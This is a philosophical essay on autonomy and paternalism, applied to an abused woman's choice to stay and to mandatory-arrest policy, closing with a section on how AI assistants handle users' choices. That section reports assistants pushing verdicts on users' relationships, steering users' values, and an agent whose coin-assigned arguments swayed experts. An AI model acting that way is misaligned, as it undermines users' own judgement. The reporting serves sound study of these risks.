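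Terlazzo's account moves the value judgement from preferences to options, but somebody still has to decide which options are valuable, and people may disagree about this as much as they do about preferences. A man might reflect for years on whether to be a professional gambler or a celebrity's hanger-on, the only two lives he has ever been able to imagine for himself. If neither is valuable, he fails Terlazzo's test, even though he took both seriously and chose carefully. She could drop the requirement that the options be valuable and count him as autonomous. But then a girl could become autonomous simply by reflecting on a choice between two bad marriages, and results like this made feminists want a more demanding theory.

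### Mackenzie's three dimensions

On Catriona Mackenzie's account, in her chapter of *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, edited by Veltman and Piper (2014), a woman can lack autonomy in one respect and have it in another. Mackenzie distinguishes three dimensions of autonomy, and a person can have each to a greater or lesser degree. She thinks philosophers are wrong to look for a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions for autonomy, as if it were a substance like water or gold.

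Self-determination requires political and personal liberties, such as freedom from violence, as well as a reasonable range of opportunities. For self-governance, Mackenzie adopts Christman's test of non-alienation and adds emotional and imaginative skills, such as being able to picture oneself living differently. Self-authorisation includes being ready to answer for one's commitments, having appropriate self-respect and self-trust, and being recognised by others as able to decide for oneself.

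The dimensions affect one another, but a person can have much of one and little of another. A Pirzada woman who weighs the heat against her reputation and the cinema may have much self-governance but little self-determination. The physician's wife has enough freedom to go out and can still reason well, but she has lost her self-authorisation. Mackenzie uses the distinction to correct Oshana. She agrees with Oshana that severe constraints damage autonomy, but rejects Oshana's conclusion that people who live under them do not govern themselves.

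Mackenzie denies that a low score on any dimension justifies paternalism. If other people's contempt has damaged a woman's capacity to govern herself, Mackenzie sees this as a reason to reform the institutions that treat her with contempt and to support her in making decisions, but not to make them for her. Mackenzie also holds that people are moral equals who deserve respect as sources of valid claims, and that this status does not vary in degree or depend on context. On this view, a woman's status as a person protects her from interference, however low her score.

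Khader asks how Mackenzie would weigh opportunities against self-governance, and also objects that it is ad hoc to split autonomy into parts to escape the charge of paternalism. In Khader's view, the split complicates the theory without explaining anything a simpler one could not.

Khader adds a counterexample in which sexism has kept a girl out of an advanced mathematics class, but she goes to the wrong room and ends up taking it. Khader thinks a theory like Mackenzie's implies that the girl exercised her autonomy by attending. This seems unfair to Mackenzie, who defines self-determination as the freedom and opportunity to make and carry out choices. The girl did not choose the class, so she learned some mathematics but did not determine anything. She would have had more self-determination if she had known the class was open to her, even if she had then decided to take music.

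The objection that the split is ad hoc is stronger, but it does not affect the protection Mackenzie offers. That protection rests on equal standing, so she can explain why a reformer may not force opportunities on an unwilling woman without ranking the three dimensions of autonomy. The drawback is that she must give up the usual liberal view that people are protected because they are autonomous. Khader could also accept equal standing while keeping a simpler concept of autonomy.

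Mackenzie's theory also relies on value judgements. She treats the opportunities that self-determination requires as a matter of justice, and she requires people's self-respect and self-trust to be "appropriate" without settling how to tell when they are. Her distinctions are most useful to someone who has already decided not to overrule a woman and wants to know how to help. For example, a woman who reasons well and trusts her own judgement but has no money needs money rather than assertiveness training.

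## What each account permits when a woman stays with an abusive partner

Suppose Helen's husband has hit her several times in the past year, and she knows he may do it again. She is a competent adult. When a support worker at a women's centre asks Helen what she wants to do, she says she wants to stay with him. Theorists of autonomy disagree about whether this choice is Helen's own. A worker who has decided not to overrule Helen still has to decide what to do for her, and needs to know whether this disagreement affects that decision.

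### Eight ways to respond

The worker, or the authorities she could call on, might respond in eight ways, which run roughly from the least constraining to the most:

1. Leave her alone. The worker notes Helen's answer and closes the file.
2. Inform her. The worker explains what the law can do and what the dangers are.
3. Question and discuss. The worker asks Helen for her reasons and says so if she disagrees with them.
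4. Support her confidence. The worker lets Helen run the conversation, takes her opinions seriously and introduces her to people who will do the same.
5. Add real options. The worker finds Helen some money, a flat or a lawyer, and Helen can use them or not.
6. Withhold help. The centre refuses to pay for Helen's counselling unless she moves out.
7. Restrict the choice. A court forbids the husband to come home, whatever Helen wants.
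8. Coerce her. Officials force Helen to leave, for example by threatening to take her children away if she stays.

Neither a frank conversation nor the offer of a flat takes anything away from Helen. Withholding help is harder to rank among the interventions. The centre may have no duty to pay for counselling, but if it refuses in order to push Helen out of the marriage for her own good, it acts paternalistically by Christman's definition. The ranking is also only approximate. Losing her counsellor might harm Helen more than a court order that keeps her husband away for one night, and a worker who closes a woman's file may also harm her, as Irina's case showed.

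Honest information has to include the dangers of leaving. NCJFCJ (2012), an association of American juvenile and family court judges, warns that abusers often become more violent when a woman leaves and afterwards, to punish her or get her back. It reports that husbands are 25 times more likely to victimise wives who have separated from them than wives who have not, and that 65 per cent of people killed in domestic violence had already separated from their abusers. These are older American figures, and women with the most violent husbands may be the likeliest to leave, so the comparison does not measure how much danger leaving adds. But Helen could be right that moving out this month would be more dangerous than staying, and she may know more about her husband than a worker who treats her decision as a sign of confusion.

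### Four reasons for the same answer

Helen's answer might have any of four explanations. She may have thought about the danger, her marriage vows and her children, and still endorse staying. She may believe that a wife must obey her husband, who has told her to stay. She may think she is too stupid to judge whether her marriage is bad, because her husband has told her so for years. Or she may reason well and trust her own judgement, but live with a man who keeps her wages, holds the only car key and rings her workplace to check that she is there.

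The table applies the five accounts to each version of Helen.

| Account | Endorses staying | Believes a wife must obey | Thinks herself unfit to judge | Husband controls money and movement | Steps the account supports | Steps it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christman | Autonomous if learning how the wish arose would not alienate her from it | Autonomous if she could question the belief and would keep it | Doubtful if he has intimidated her | Autonomous if she can still reflect freely | Permits information and new options; Christman requires workers to discuss and encourage | Restriction and coercion if she fails the test |
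| Friedman | Autonomous | Autonomous if she has reaffirmed the belief | Unclear, because her reflection is less reliable | Possibly autonomous, but her reflection is less reliable | Permits discussion; favours respect for a reaffirmed choice | Legal action against the husband |
| Stoljar | Autonomous if no false norm misleads her | Not autonomous if she cannot see that the norm is false | Depends on why she doubts herself | Possibly autonomous (2000); not free to defy the norm (2014) | Discussing the norm; money and housing (2014) | Overriding a choice that rests on a false norm |
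| Benson | Autonomous | Autonomous if she feels fit to answer for her choice | Not autonomous | Autonomous if she keeps her sense of worth | Supporting her confidence | A single intervention in an emergency |
| Oshana | Probably not autonomous | Probably not autonomous | Probably not autonomous | Not autonomous | Money, housing and legal protection | Oshana permits some restriction and coercion |

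Oshana's verdicts hardly vary because all four versions of Helen live with a man who can hurt them when he likes. A woman in that position lacks secure control over her life, however carefully she has thought about it. Oshana's account therefore does not help the worker tell the four versions apart, but it does direct her to the threat they all face. The other theorists can consider the violence only as something that affects Helen's mind.

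Stoljar's verdict on the Helen who doubts herself depends on the source of the doubt. If Helen thinks that women in general are poor judges of a marriage, she accepts a false norm, and Stoljar's 2000 theory applies directly. If she thinks that other women judge well and only she is stupid, she has a false belief about one person, and it is unclear which false norm Stoljar could point to. For Benson, Helen lacks autonomy if she no longer thinks she can answer for what she does, wherever the doubt came from.

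The two accounts differ more in their diagnosis of Helen than in the help they permit. The worker could explain the law, ask Helen for her reasons, listen respectfully and offer her a flat without first deciding whether Christman or Oshana is right. The diagnosis matters more if the worker can afford only one kind of help. Helen needs money if her husband keeps her wages, but if she thinks she is stupid, she may turn down a flat because she does not believe she could manage alone.

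### The premises that no theory of autonomy supplies

Suppose the worker concludes that Helen's choice is not her own. To infer from this that she should build up Helen's confidence, the worker must also accept that helpers ought to promote autonomy. Christman accepts this, so he thinks workers have a duty to help people reflect. Another theorist could use the same test of autonomy but deny that anyone has such a duty.

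To justify keeping Helen away from her husband by force, the worker also has to assume that people may override choices that are not autonomous. Stoljar's and Benson's theories do not include this assumption. Oshana accepts it in some cases, but would still need evidence that a particular intervention would leave Helen better off.

The degree of danger also matters, though none of these definitions of autonomy includes it. Most people would consider stronger measures for a Helen whose husband has choked her and bought a gun than for one whose husband slapped her twice, even if both have thought equally carefully about staying. Someone who would drag the Helen in greater danger out of the house, although she fully understands the danger, is a hard paternalist and has to argue that the risk of death can outweigh a competent person's decision. It would not help to call her non-autonomous just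 because she accepts a risk that others would refuse.

Holding Helen back for a few minutes is much easier to defend. If she is about to walk into the house and a police officer knows that her husband is waiting there with the gun, the officer may stop her and warn her. This is soft paternalism, since Helen lacks a fact that she would want, and all five theorists could accept it.

Fear is a harder case than ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss thinks people govern themselves unless an affliction such as intense fear, anxiety or depression distorts their reasoning. Helen may well be frightened, but her fear may make her judge her husband's moods more accurately than anyone else does. The worker would therefore have to show that fear has distorted Helen's thinking and not merely influenced it.

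Even if Helen is fully autonomous, the worker can still warn her, argue with her and offer her somewhere to live. Someone may also need to protect her children, who have not chosen to stay.

These theories support withholding help least. If the centre gave Helen money only on the condition that she leave, it would be using money to control her, as her husband already does. If she doubts her own judgement, the condition would also confirm that other people think she cannot be trusted to decide. These objections hold even though Oshana's account might seem to support the condition, because Helen would have more control over her life elsewhere.

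### Acting against the husband

The police may arrest a man who has hit his wife without relying on a theory of autonomy, because he has harmed another person, just as if he had attacked a stranger. Helen agreed to go on living with him, which is not the same as agreeing to let him hit her. Even if she asks the police to let him go, they may have reasons to refuse other than her own good, such as the risk that he will hit the children or the next woman he lives with.

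This justification does not cover everything that the law does to him. Suk (2009), in *At Home in the Law*, describes how, after an arrest for minor domestic violence, prosecutors in many American jurisdictions routinely ask a court to ban the man from the home, whether or not the woman wants this. They may later have the order made "permanent" as part of a plea deal. Even if the woman asks him to come home, the police can arrest him for being there or for telephoning her, and they may visit unannounced to check. Suk calls the result "state-imposed de facto divorce".

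An earlier article, *Criminal Law Comes Home* (Suk, 2006), explains that such orders allow the law to treat a man's presence at home as a proxy for violence. If Helen's husband comes to dinner because she invited him, he has not yet harmed anyone. If the state forbids the dinner to save Helen from her own decision, it treats her paternalistically, even though he is the one it arrests. In Harvard Law School's *Professor Jeanne Suk asks when protection orders go too far*, Suk argues that these orders are meant to protect women's autonomy, and that a woman who asks for one presumably thinks it will help her. But in many places, the woman does not decide whether there will be an order.

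In her 2003 book, Friedman defends mandatory arrest and prosecution even when the woman opposes them, but she thinks support workers should respect a woman's decision to stay. Violence damages women's autonomy, so a legal system that deters it may promote their autonomy in the long run, even if it frustrates what a particular woman wants now. Friedman also thinks abuse usually reduces autonomy only temporarily, so a worker has no reason to treat Helen as permanently incapable.

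These recommendations are compatible. Helen's choice to stay may be autonomous, but whether the state prosecutes her husband is not entirely up to her, just as it is not entirely up to a burglary victim whether the burglar is prosecuted. The two decisions are harder to separate when prosecutors need her evidence. If they threaten to jail Helen unless she testifies, they coerce her as well as her husband. They could say that courts also compel witnesses of other crimes to testify, for the sake of future victims. That would make the threat non-paternalistic, but it would still be hard on a woman who has to go home afterwards.

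Stark (1996), in *Mandatory Arrest of Batterers*, defends mandatory arrest on more openly political grounds. He calls violence against women a political fact and connects it with civil rights. On that view, Helen may not decline an arrest, because other women also learn from it that the law will protect them. The legal scholar Linda Mills argues against the feminist position that mandatory arrest, prosecution and reporting serve the best interests of all battered women. Both could be right, because a policy may be good for women as a group and bad for Helen. In that case, its defenders should admit that they are asking her to be worse off for other people's sake, rather than tell her that it is for her own good.

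Goodmark (2021), in *Gender-Based Violence, Law Reform, and the Criminalization of Survivors of Violence*, argues that America's reliance on criminal law has led to more arrests, convictions and prison sentences for victims of violence, and that this may be its most serious unintended consequence. If Helen hits back and a neighbour calls the police, officers who are required to make an arrest may arrest Helen.

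Gauthier-Chung (2017), in *Hounded Women*, tries to resolve a feminist dispute over New York County's protocol for intimate partner abuse. She thinks feminists disagree because they conceive of oppressed people's autonomy differently, and she recommends a structural conception based on Joseph Raz's. Her title recalls Raz's example of a woman on a desert island who lacks autonomy because a wild animal is hunting her. Gauthier-Chung can therefore acknowledge abused women's agency and still support interventions that aim to end the coercion they suffer.

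This is an attractive reply to the fear that relational theories insult the people they describe. Someone can shoot the animal without thinking that the woman is confused. Khader accepts that this part of her criticism doesn't apply to Gauthier-Chung, who assumes for practical purposes that everyone has the psychological capacities for autonomy. But Khader thinks Gauthier-Chung's view is especially open to her other objections, because it treats the autonomy that matters in politics as entirely a matter of opportunities.

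Another possible difficulty is that Helen is fond of her husband and has children with him, whereas the woman on the island has no such ties to the animal. Ending the husband's violence gives Helen options she lacked, but banning him from the house also takes away one she wants, which is to live with him without the violence. The comparison therefore supports stopping the attacks much better than it supports a permanent order against her wishes. If he will attack her whenever he is at home, the option she wants does not exist, but a court would need evidence that this is true of him in particular.

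### What arrest did in Milwaukee

Anyone who coerces people for their own good needs evidence that it will help them. Over half of American states made arrest mandatory for minor domestic assaults in the 1980s, partly because an experiment in Minnesota had found that arrested men offended less over the next six months. Five repeat experiments had mixed results. Arrest reduced further violence by men who had jobs, but in some cities it increased violence by men who did not. A combined analysis of all six experiments found a small benefit on average.

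One of these repetitions took place in Milwaukee between April 1987 and August 1988. When police officers had grounds to arrest someone for a minor domestic assault, they telephoned the research team, and a researcher opened a sealed envelope containing the officers' instructions. In a third of cases they arrested the suspect and held him for about eleven hours, in a third they arrested him and held him for about four and a half hours, and in a third they read out a warning and left. They followed the instructions in 98 per cent of cases. The experiment excluded cases of serious injury, and prosecutors took up only about 5 per cent of the arrests. It covered 1,200 cases and 1,125 victims, of whom 89 per cent were women and 70 per cent were African-American.

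Twenty-three years later, researchers searched public records for deaths among the victims. Time reports that 91 had died, 70 in the arrest group and 21 in the warning group. The arrest group was about twice as large, so the rates are more informative than the counts. About 93 of every 1,000 victims whose partners were arrested had died, compared with 57 of every 1,000 whose partners were only warned, which is a 64 per cent higher risk of death.

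Only three of the 91 deaths were murders, and the murder rate was the same in both groups, so murder does not explain the difference. Most of the deaths were from heart disease and other illnesses. The difference was almost entirely among African-American victims, whose death rate was 98 per cent higher after an arrest than after a warning. For white victims it was 9 per cent higher, which could easily be chance. Among African-American victims with jobs, 14 of the 125 whose partners were arrested had died, compared with none of the 67 whose partners were warned. Lawrence Sherman, one of the researchers, suggested to Time that victims with jobs may have been more afraid of losing respect when the police took their partners away.

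Random assignment makes these results much harder to dismiss than those of an ordinary comparison, in which the police might have arrested the more dangerous men. But they are less certain than one would think from the headline figure. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 2 per cent higher risk to a 163 per cent higher one, so the true effect could be very small. The researchers had not predicted the result, and they tested 22 differences between subgroups and found four statistically significant. The arrest and warning groups also differed somewhat in employment and previous arrests, but adjusting for this increased the estimated effect. Nobody had interviewed the victims after the first six months, so the idea that stress from the arrest shortened their lives is a guess. A separate study, which compared women whose partners had killed them with other abused women, found that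 arrest protected against domestic murder.

Antonia Vann of Asha Family Services, who works with victims, says in WPR's *Domestic violence prevention groups say mandatory arrest policy helps* that the findings do not match her experience. The experiment also could not show whether mandatory arrest deters other men in the city from hitting their partners. Arrest may harm the arrested men too. *Increased Homicide Victimization of Suspects Arrested for Domestic Assault* (Sherman and Harris, 2013) found that, over the same 23 years, suspects whom the police had arrested were more likely to be murdered.

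For the debate about autonomy, the experiment's main limit is that officers followed the envelope even if the victim begged them to do otherwise. The results compare arrest with a warning, not overriding a victim's wishes with respecting them, so they do not show that overruling a woman harms her. They do give officials good reason to doubt that arrest reliably benefits the woman it is meant to protect, and the paternalistic case for arresting Helen's husband against her wishes depends on that benefit. Friedman's case depends on it less, because she also relies on the effect on women in general, but she would have to count the deaths against arrest.

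### Changing a norm by ban or by discussion

Arresting one man does little to change the belief that a wife must obey. Clare Chambers's proposed ban on breast implants would use the law to change a different norm. If one woman refuses surgery on her own, others may think less of her. A ban would stop everyone at once, so women would no longer need the surgery to keep up with each other.

Khader agrees that changing norms usually takes a high degree of coordination. But she describes Chambers as a notable exception among feminists, most of whom reject hard paternalism. She also thinks her own objections to paternalism apply to the ban, including her objection about what Lydia would lose.

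Meredith, for example, has a partner who would find her more attractive with breast implants. If a ban on implants works, her daughters may grow up among people who care less about breast size, but Meredith immediately loses the option of surgery and still lives with a partner who has not changed his mind. Chambers can defend the ban as fair to women as a group. That may be a good argument, but it is not a reason to think Meredith now governs herself better.

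The education programmes on genital cutting that Meyers praises leave the decision with the women. Women practise using their imagination, and nobody punishes a woman who finishes the course and still supports cutting. Christman and Friedman would approve of this, and so could Stoljar, since a woman who can imagine living without a norm is better able to see that it is false.

Chambers's argument also shows how such a programme may fail. If men in a village will marry only women who have undergone cutting, a mother who has changed her mind may still have her daughter cut so that the girl can marry. Discussion can solve this if enough families take part and agree to stop together. Laws against cutting are not always paternalistic. When parents decide for a small girl, a law that stops them protects her from their decision and does not override her own.

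Both approaches could be applied to the Helen who believes that wives must obey. The worker could invite her to a group where women from her church discuss what they think marriage requires. Helen might leave with the same belief, better able to defend it, or she might find that she had never really held it. The nearest equivalent to Chambers's ban would be a law against living with a violent partner. It might weaken the idea that wives should put up with violence, but it would do so by punishing couples in Helen's position, and women might stop calling the police for fear of losing their homes.

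### A relational test for public health

Carter, Entwistle and Little (2015), in *Relational conceptions of paternalism*, propose a test for public health measures that influence people without forbidding them anything. On their test, an intervention is paternalistic if it undermines any of Mackenzie's three dimensions of autonomy (self-determination, self-governance and self-authorisation) and its defenders justify this by appeal to health or welfare. They leave out any requirement about consent because a government could not get every citizen's active consent before acting.

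Carter and colleagues apply the test to three policies. In 2012 the mayor of New York, Michael Bloomberg, tried to ban the sale of sugary drinks in portions larger than about half a litre, and critics accused him of running a "nanny state". Carter and colleagues think the ban was probably not paternalistic, because the freedom to buy a giant drink is too trivial to affect anyone's autonomy. They are much more critical of LiveLighter, an Australian advertising campaign, even though it forbade nothing. It showed internal organs throbbing in yellow "toxic fat" and linked this to habits such as eating cold pizza from the fridge at night. Because the campaign presents fat bodies as disgusting, it may damage people's self-respect and standing with others.

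The third policy requires tuberculosis patients to take their medicine while a health worker watches. How paternalistic this is depends on how the worker goes about it. A patient who has to wait at home for every dose may lose his job, and a worker who assumes that anyone who misses a dose is ignorant or bad may damage his confidence. A worker who asks him why he missed it and arranges the visits around his shifts does much less harm to his autonomy. (Supervision can also protect the people he might infect, which would not be a paternalistic reason for it.)

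The test is good at detecting harm that a list of forbidden actions would miss, but its verdict on the drinks is less convincing. If the mayor stops a man from buying a large drink to protect the man's health, it seems more accurate to call the mayor paternalistic about something unimportant. Calling the ban non-paternalistic also lets officials decide which freedoms are trivial, and Khader's example of Lydia suggests that outsiders often misjudge what a practice is worth to the people who follow it. Consent also matters more in Helen's case than in the mayor's, because the worker has only one person to ask.

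Within those limits, the test is useful for judging campaigns about domestic violence. A health department poster with the slogan "Only a fool stays" would restrict nobody, and it might be classed as information on the list of eight responses. But if a woman already believes her husband when he says she is too stupid to judge her marriage, the poster would reinforce that belief. A poster with a telephone number and a promise that callers will not have to leave home would reach the same woman without doing so.

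## How AI assistants are instructed and tested on users' choices

An AI assistant such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT falls between a poster, which gives everyone the same message, and a support worker, who can spend an hour finding out what Helen thinks. It replies to each person individually, but it often has only what she has typed to work from, and the same model serves millions of other people. Its developer therefore has to decide in advance how it should respond when a user makes a choice that looks bad for her. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their rules.

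### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude in *Claude's Constitution*, which it also uses to train the model. The version cited here, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith and published on 22 January 2026, asks Claude to consider both a user's autonomy and her wellbeing when deciding how to help.

Respecting autonomy means respecting "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug in a way that seems unwise, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it her way. This rule doesn't test the user's choice, so it is neither procedural nor substantive. In Daventry's terms, it gives her authority over her own life, however well she governs it.

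Under the rule on wellbeing, Claude should give weight to the user's "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic. The rule is substantive, but like Khader's theory of adaptive preferences, it concerns her welfare and not her autonomy.

A third rule, about people who come to depend on Claude, combines a procedural test with a substantive one. The procedural test is whether the reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude need not teach her. But Askell and Carlsmith make an exception, based on a substantive test, if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in the person's interest. A lonely man might reflect carefully and still want to spend every evening talking to Claude, even though this may not be in his interest. When someone relies on Claude for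 emotional support, Askell and Carlsmith recommend that Claude provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too, so the man would lose nothing.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to avoid several ways of being unhelpful, including lecturing people who have not asked for ethical guidance and being condescending about their ability to make informed decisions. Claude should not give someone a weaker answer while implying that it is the best available. It may refuse all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must make clear that it is not helping fully. This rules out much of what the doctor does when she hides a treatment from her patient, but Claude could still act paternalistically by openly refusing to help in order to protect the user from her own choice.

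The constitution contains no formula for weighing autonomy against wellbeing. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and they accept that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable. Two conversations about the same choice could end differently because Claude judged the user's long-term good differently in each. The same problem arose with the two nurses who applied Stoljar's test to the same patient.

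### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

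*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary comparing the new version with the old, quotes OpenAI's guidance on users who might change their minds. OpenAI wants its model, GPT, to consider how a user might respond to new information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, GPT can point out to someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But GPT should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what people really want risks "paternalism or worse".

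This rule is procedural, and it guards against the unfair guesswork that worried Quante. GPT may guess what the user would think on reflection when deciding what to mention, but only her actual decision determines what happens. If she reads the warning and still wants to send the email, GPT's guess that she will regret it doesn't entitle it to stop her. Harm minimisation is a separate, substantive value because it concerns an action's consequences rather than the user's view of the action.

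OpenAI says it wants its models to follow a chain of command, in which instructions from the company, developers and users have different degrees of authority. It argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Christman defends content-neutrality partly on similar grounds. However, OpenAI's rules are not neutral about everything, because they include safety boundaries that users cannot remove.

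The new version also makes following relevant social norms a default, as part of acting with care. This is sensible for drafting a condolence letter but harder to apply when the norm itself is in dispute. For example, a woman whose family expects wives to stay at home might ask how to tell her father-in-law that she is going back to work. Benson's early theory had a similar difficulty with prevailing standards. How GPT should answer her depends on which norms count as relevant, and the value of human agency gives it a reason not to assume that the family's norm is right.

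Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The angry email example has an obvious answer because most people who send one regret it. The Deferential Wife is a harder case, because she has already heard the objections to her way of life and another chance to reflect may change nothing.

Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Researchers therefore have to observe assistants' behaviour to find out how they treat users' choices.

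### Inauthentic judgements in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions do not fit her values.

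A value judgement is inauthentic if it does not match the person's own values. Sharma and colleagues define values as "deeper guiding principles that transcend particular situations", not passing preferences. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the forest is ecologically important, but she is pressured in a conversation with an assistant, without noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. Her judgement is then not her own, even though her facts are right. Pressure towards protecting the forest would be just as disempowering if it moved her away from what she cares about.

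The definition is therefore content-neutral, and it most resembles a procedural account. Sharma and colleagues look for regret, as when a user sent a message Claude had drafted and later said "it wasn't me". This is close to the alienation in Christman's later test. But Christman also asks how a person came to hold her deeper values, whereas Sharma and colleagues judge everything else by those values. They say each person must discover her values for herself, which raises Killmister's question of whether there is a true self to discover.

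They also differ from Christman in requiring accurate beliefs. The wife who wrongly expects her husband to reform can be autonomous on Christman's account, but she is disempowered on theirs. They leave out most of what matters to Oshana. A prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his values, and someone who wants close friends but cannot find any may be fully empowered. Deference is not disempowering in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them.

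A transcript rarely shows a person's deeper values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has the potential to disempower her patient because she controls his treatment and much of what he knows about it, even if she never misuses that control. For value judgements, the potential arises when a user leaves moral questions to Claude. It is moderate if he regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether he is a good person, and severe if he systematically relies on Claude for moral judgement and says he trusts nobody else's.

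The researchers first used a small language model to remove conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation on a four-point scale from none to severe. People also rated a sample, and over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs. That is a generous standard on a four-point scale, because it counts a severe case rated moderate as agreement.

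The most common severe cases, in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

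In some of the conversations about relationships, Claude called a third party "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do, without helping her work out what she valued. Sharma and colleagues have good reason to worry about this, because Claude has heard only one side. But an assistant can also be too reluctant to say that someone is being wronged. If a conversation had only helped Vasanti clarify the values she already had, she might still not have seen that her husband was violating her rights. Telling a woman in her position that the law forbids such violence may inform her judgement without replacing it.

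Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no confirmed distortion of value judgements. They stress that these are probably underestimates, since a user who comes to regret a decision may never return to say so. The lack of confirmed cases for value judgements is especially hard to interpret, because someone whose moral judgement has shifted will probably agree with the new judgement and not complain. Benson made much the same objection to Christman's test.

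Anthropic's public summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), describes the study as finding how often AI "undermines users' autonomous judgment". Most of the study's figures concern conversations in which this could happen, so the study supports a weaker claim.

The study also recorded four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: emotional attachment, dependence, vulnerability and treating Claude as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. The researchers found both potential and actual disempowerment more often when these conditions were more severe. In some conversations, users told Claude "you know better than me" and asked permission for basic decisions. Sharma and colleagues treat such deference only as a risk factor, since patients also rely on doctors. On Benson's account, a user who no longer feels fit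 to answer for what she does has lost her autonomy, even if all the advice she gets matches her values.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may prefer in the short term what harms them in the long term, or may have a robust desire to defer. The finding is a warning for developers who train models on such ratings, but it does not show that the users were wrong to be pleased, since some may have wanted a clear answer and received a good one.

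Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations. Claude may have changed, or different people may have started leaving ratings, and the researchers do not claim to know which. All the figures come from single conversations with one company's assistant, so they cannot show the effects of asking for advice every day for a year.

### Experts who made an assistant's view their own

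An experiment on experts shows that a user's approval is weak evidence that a judgement is her own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the experts did not know about the coin flips.

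The experts chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Yet more than half said that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

On Friedman's account, many of these choices may be autonomous, because the experts reaffirmed them. This could be right, since people often make a colleague's good argument their own. Christman would ask whether the experts would still stand by their choices after learning about the coin. An expert might not mind, because she thought both options were sound, or she might feel used. Either way, a developer cannot measure an assistant's influence just by asking people whose idea it was.

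### HumanAgencyBench

In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 assistants with invented users. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape her future willingly through action, and divide support for it into six kinds of behaviour. For each kind, a language model wrote 3,000 possible user messages, and the researchers selected 500 varied, high-quality ones. Another model graded each assistant's replies, deducting points from ten for each fault. The table gives the average scores of the 20 assistants as percentages.

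| Behaviour | What the invented user does | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value above a conventional benefit | Helping her act on that value | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | Correcting it unprompted | 30.7% |
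| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision for her | Leaving the decision to her | 38.7% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Guiding her towards it | 30.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the limits | 37.2% |

These scores are for models that companies have since replaced, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, so they are a poor guide to how today's assistants behave. But the differences between developers still suggest that a model can score well on one aspect of supporting a user's agency and poorly on another. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and averaged 60.7 per cent for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 21.2 per cent for OpenAI's. However, Anthropic's models scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, averaging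 23.3 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for Meta's.

The test of value manipulation is content-neutral. An invented user might care more about palindromic numbers than about money, and an assistant loses points if it steers her towards the money. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values partly to avoid conflicts with laws or company policies. But an assistant that respects a harmless fondness for palindromes might behave quite differently towards a woman who gives up her wages because she thinks wives should not have money.

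Two of the other tests rely on an ideal of independence that some users reject. In the test of important decisions, the user asks the assistant to decide for her, often saying that she is too stressed to do it herself, and the assistant scores well by declining. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that a person is less fully the source of her own actions if, after a single message, she lets an assistant decide something like whether to quit her job. They also acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with them about relationships with assistants. A benchmark that always rewards independence could also bring back the ideal of the self-made man that feminists criticized. Asking the stressed user what worries her most would help her more than a bare refusal, and would still leave the decision with her.

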